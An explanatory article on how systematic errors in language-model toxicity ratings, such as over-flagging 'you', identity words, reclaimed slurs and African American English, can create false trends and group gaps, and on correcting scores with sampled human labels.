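For the trend with depth, deep comments have positive weights and shallow ones have negative weights. For a gap between two groups, each of the n_a texts about group a has the weight 1/n_a, and each of the n_b texts about group b has the weight −1/n_b. Replacing the raters' labels with the model's flags changes the result by

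L(Y) − L(Z) = (TPR − FPR − 1) · L(Z) + S_FP + S_TP

Here TPR and FPR are the model's true-positive and false-positive rates for the whole collection. The other two terms are

S_FP = Σ w_i · (Y_i − FPR), summed over the non-toxic comments

S_TP = Σ w_i · (Y_i − TPR), summed over the toxic comments

If the model's errors are the same everywhere, S_FP and S_TP are zero on average, and only the first term remains. That term shrinks the difference, as in the first section. With a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 5%, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.5 points.

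If false positives are more common where the weights are positive, S_FP is above zero even when there is no real difference. For Haiku's trend with depth, the three terms are 0.06, 0.94 and 0.04, so uneven false positives cause nearly all of the false rise. For two groups, the result is the first section's formula with the overall error rates in place of group b's.

A larger sample reduces random errors, but not errors that differ systematically between the groups being compared. This matters for studies of change over time. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) found that comments in Reddit's largest political forum became less toxic after ChatGPT's release. They also found signs that some users had started writing with its help. If those users' comments contained "you" less often, a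 rater with Haiku's fault would give lower toxicity scores even if people were just as hostile. Checking the scores against human labels from before and after the release would show whether this had happened.

The usual correction for a classifier's errors can enlarge a false trend. It divides the measured trend by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), which is 0.463 for Haiku, so a false trend of 0.93 becomes 2.02. The division restores a real trend that errors have shrunk, but it also enlarges any trend created by error rates that differ across depths. The correction therefore needs separate error rates for each depth, just as a bias study needs them for each group.

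### Why high agreement with humans is not enough

Before relying on a language model, researchers usually check how well it agrees with human labels. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of comments with matching labels, and p_e is the share expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated. Haiku's labels match the gold labels on 80.0% of comments. Unrelated labels with the same proportions of toxic comments would match on 73.5%, so kappa is 6.5/26.5, or 0.25. The correction matters because toxic comments are rare. A program that called every comment non-toxic would match the gold labels on 92.4% of comments, but its kappa would be 0.

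Kappa depends on how many errors a model makes, but not on where it makes them. Suppose a model flags as many comments as the raters do and has a kappa of 0.9, above the 0.71 that the best classifiers in the study reached on these comments. It would still make about 8,800 false positives and miss about as many toxic comments. If the false positives were all in the deepest replies and the misses were all near the top of threads, toxicity would appear to rise by 1.65 points per level. With the opposite arrangement, it would appear to fall by 1.30. Yue and Vance prove that a model with this kappa could produce almost any trend in between.

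The same arithmetic applies to groups. For example, a set of 10,000 comments might include 1,000 that mention group a, with 8% toxic both among these and among the rest. A model with a kappa of 0.9 that flags 800 comments makes about 74 false positives and 74 misses. If all the false positives mention group a and none of the misses do, the model flags 15.4% of the comments about group a and 7.2% of the others, a gap of about eight points even though the true rates are equal.

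Real models rarely come close to these extremes. Among the language models and classifiers in the study, those with higher agreement usually produced smaller distortions, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed the direction of a trend. But agreement was little help in choosing among the seven language models. The table compares them when each flags about as many comments as the raters did.

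| Model | Kappa | False rise (points per level) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.19 |

Sonnet agreed most closely with the raters but distorted the trend most. Gemma also flagged text containing "you" as toxic too often, but other errors cancelled out the effect on the trend.

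A more direct check uses only the comments that humans call non-toxic. A model's flag rate on these should not depend on the comparison being made. Haiku's rate rose by 1.02 points per level, while a single human rater's rose by 0.01. The equivalent check in a bias study is to compare the groups' false-positive rates.

### What would have to hold for demographic groups

Yue and Vance did not test whether language models treat demographic groups differently. They checked the effect of identity mentions only in older classifiers, some of which had false-positive rates up to 3.6 times as high on comments that mention an identity group.

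They ranked 14 news sites by their share of toxic comments, which was the closest they came to comparing groups. The human labels clearly showed which site was more toxic in 74 pairs, and Haiku's labels reversed the order in 16 of those pairs. A classifier trained on Civil Comments reversed only one, but it had the advantage of learning from the same raters' labels.

The same failure would distort a comparison of two groups only if the model over-flagged some feature of harmless text, that feature was more common in the texts about one group, and other errors did not cancel out the effect. Haiku flagged non-toxic comments with a second-person word 16.9 points more often than those without one. If 40% of the harmless comments about one group contained such a word and 20% of those about another did, the false-positive rates would differ by about 3.4 points (16.9 × 0.2), even if the groups'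 names had no effect on the model's ratings.

The word "you" may matter less in studies of chatbots. Haiku also over-flagged "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, but not overall in a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, where most turns address the other speaker. Researchers who compare chatbot replies would have to look for other features that their rater over-flags.

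Identity words and dialects are obvious candidates because they are by definition more common in texts about or by one group. Whether language models over-flag them is still an open question.

### Language models on identity words

A model's overall accuracy doesn't show which kinds of errors it makes, and these vary widely between models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) gave ten language models and guard models the same items from seven safety tests, about half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2 7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. For example, Llama flagged a harmless personal disclosure, and OLMo let through a statement that excluded a group without using a slur. A study that used Llama could therefore mistake ordinary talk about a group for hostility, and one that used OLMo could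 overlook polite hostility.

These two models had nearly the same false rise in Yue and Vance's study, where both flagged the same share of comments. Much of the contrast may therefore come from where each model sets its threshold between safe and unsafe. Moving the threshold can fix that, but it can't fix a tendency to rate one kind of harmless text as more toxic than another.

Guard models flag mentions of some groups far more often than others. Besides the difference between transgender and cisgender mentions described earlier, Stranisci and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 30.1% of sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. The rate was 95.9% for Central Americans and 26.2% for people from other regions. But C4's word list, which consists mostly of sexual terms, flagged 99.3% of the Central American mentions, so the topic of the text may again explain much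 of the gap.

Reclaimed slurs are a stricter test, because the same word can be friendly or hostile. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts covering three slurs, which members of the affected communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with these labels, measured by kappa, was between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every system agreed with the community raters less often than expected by chance. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

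Differences in the task may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers asked the community raters to suppose that the writer belonged to the group, while guard models such as WildGuard classified only the text. The guard models also produced safety labels, which the researchers had to translate into "reclaimed" or "derogatory".

Explaining reclaimed use in the prompt helped some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma improved most, but mainly because it became more lenient in general. Its average estimated probability that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. This leniency also raises the risk of missing real abuse, which a researcher who looked only at false alarms would not notice.

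### Language models on dialect

Like older classifiers, newer language models tend to rate African American English (AAE) as more toxic. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 language models rated AAE speakers as more toxic, with a mean difference of 0.091. All 19 also rated them as less educated and their tone as less professional. A gap in toxicity ratings alone doesn't prove bias, but the education ratings point to stereotyping that rude words wouldn't explain.

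*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) studied models that detect emotions rather than toxicity, but it counted false positives, so its results are closer to what a bias study needs. The best models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, in texts with many features of AAE. One model, SpanEmo, had a false-positive rate of 25% on texts with few features of the dialect and 60% on texts with many. If toxicity ratings had similar errors, a comparison between dialects would show a large gap even if people wrote equally politely in both.

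Together, these studies make it likely that some language models over-flag identity words and dialects. But none of the studies gives error rates that researchers could apply to another model, prompt or collection of texts, so they have to measure those errors on their own data.

### Correcting the scores with a sample of human labels

Yue and Vance propose to keep the model's scores but pay people to label a carefully chosen sample. Their method, Threadsafe, first buys a small number of human labels and uses them to predict how likely each comment is to be toxic. It then picks more comments for human labelling, in several rounds. It favours those that weigh most in the comparison and those whose labels are hardest to predict. The final estimate is

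Σ w_i · p_i + Σ w_i · (Z_i − p_i) / π_i

The first sum covers all comments and uses p_i, the predicted probability that comment i is toxic. The second sum covers only the comments that people labelled and uses their labels to correct the predictions, with π_i as the chance that the method picked comment i for labelling. A comment with a one-in-ten chance of being picked stands for ten comments, so its prediction error counts ten times. Because the researcher sets these chances, the prediction errors cancel out on average, however biased the model is.

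In a simple version with two groups, suppose a model flags 14% of the texts about group a and 9% of those about group b. People then label 500 randomly chosen texts about each group. They call 40 texts in each sample toxic, while the model flags 70 for group a and 45 for group b. The model's excess is 6 points for group a and 1 point for group b. Subtracting it from the model's original rates removes the gap, leaving both groups at 8%.

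The sample limits how precise the correction can be. If the model caught 26 of the 40 toxic texts in each sample, the corrected gap would have a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The human labels alone would give a margin of 3.4 points, so flags from a poor rater can make the estimate less precise. Threadsafe reduces this problem by using predicted probabilities instead of raw flags. With human labels alone, a researcher would need about 5,700 labelled texts per group to reduce the margin to one point.

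The costs on Civil Comments were of a similar order. The table shows the typical margin of error for the trend with depth in simulated audits:

| Human-labelled comments | Margin of error (points per level) |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 |
| 8,000 | 0.16 |

A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, but even 8,000 could not distinguish the raters' slight fall of 0.12 from no trend. On average, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, and they were typically three quarters as wide as those of an older method that chooses comments at random. However, a design that looks for likely toxic comments exposes raters to more abuse.

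The method estimates how the crowd would have rated all the texts, so the result depends on who the raters are and what they see. Raters who saw the preceding comment called 1.2% of a set of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. A researcher could use the method to correct a model's scores towards either figure, but not to determine which is right.

The correction also cannot remove a bias that the raters share, such as a misreading of dialect. Suppose raters wrongly call 5% of the harmless texts in a dialect toxic, and a language model correctly rates them all as harmless. The correction would count the model's accurate ratings as errors and put the raters' mistakes back into the result.
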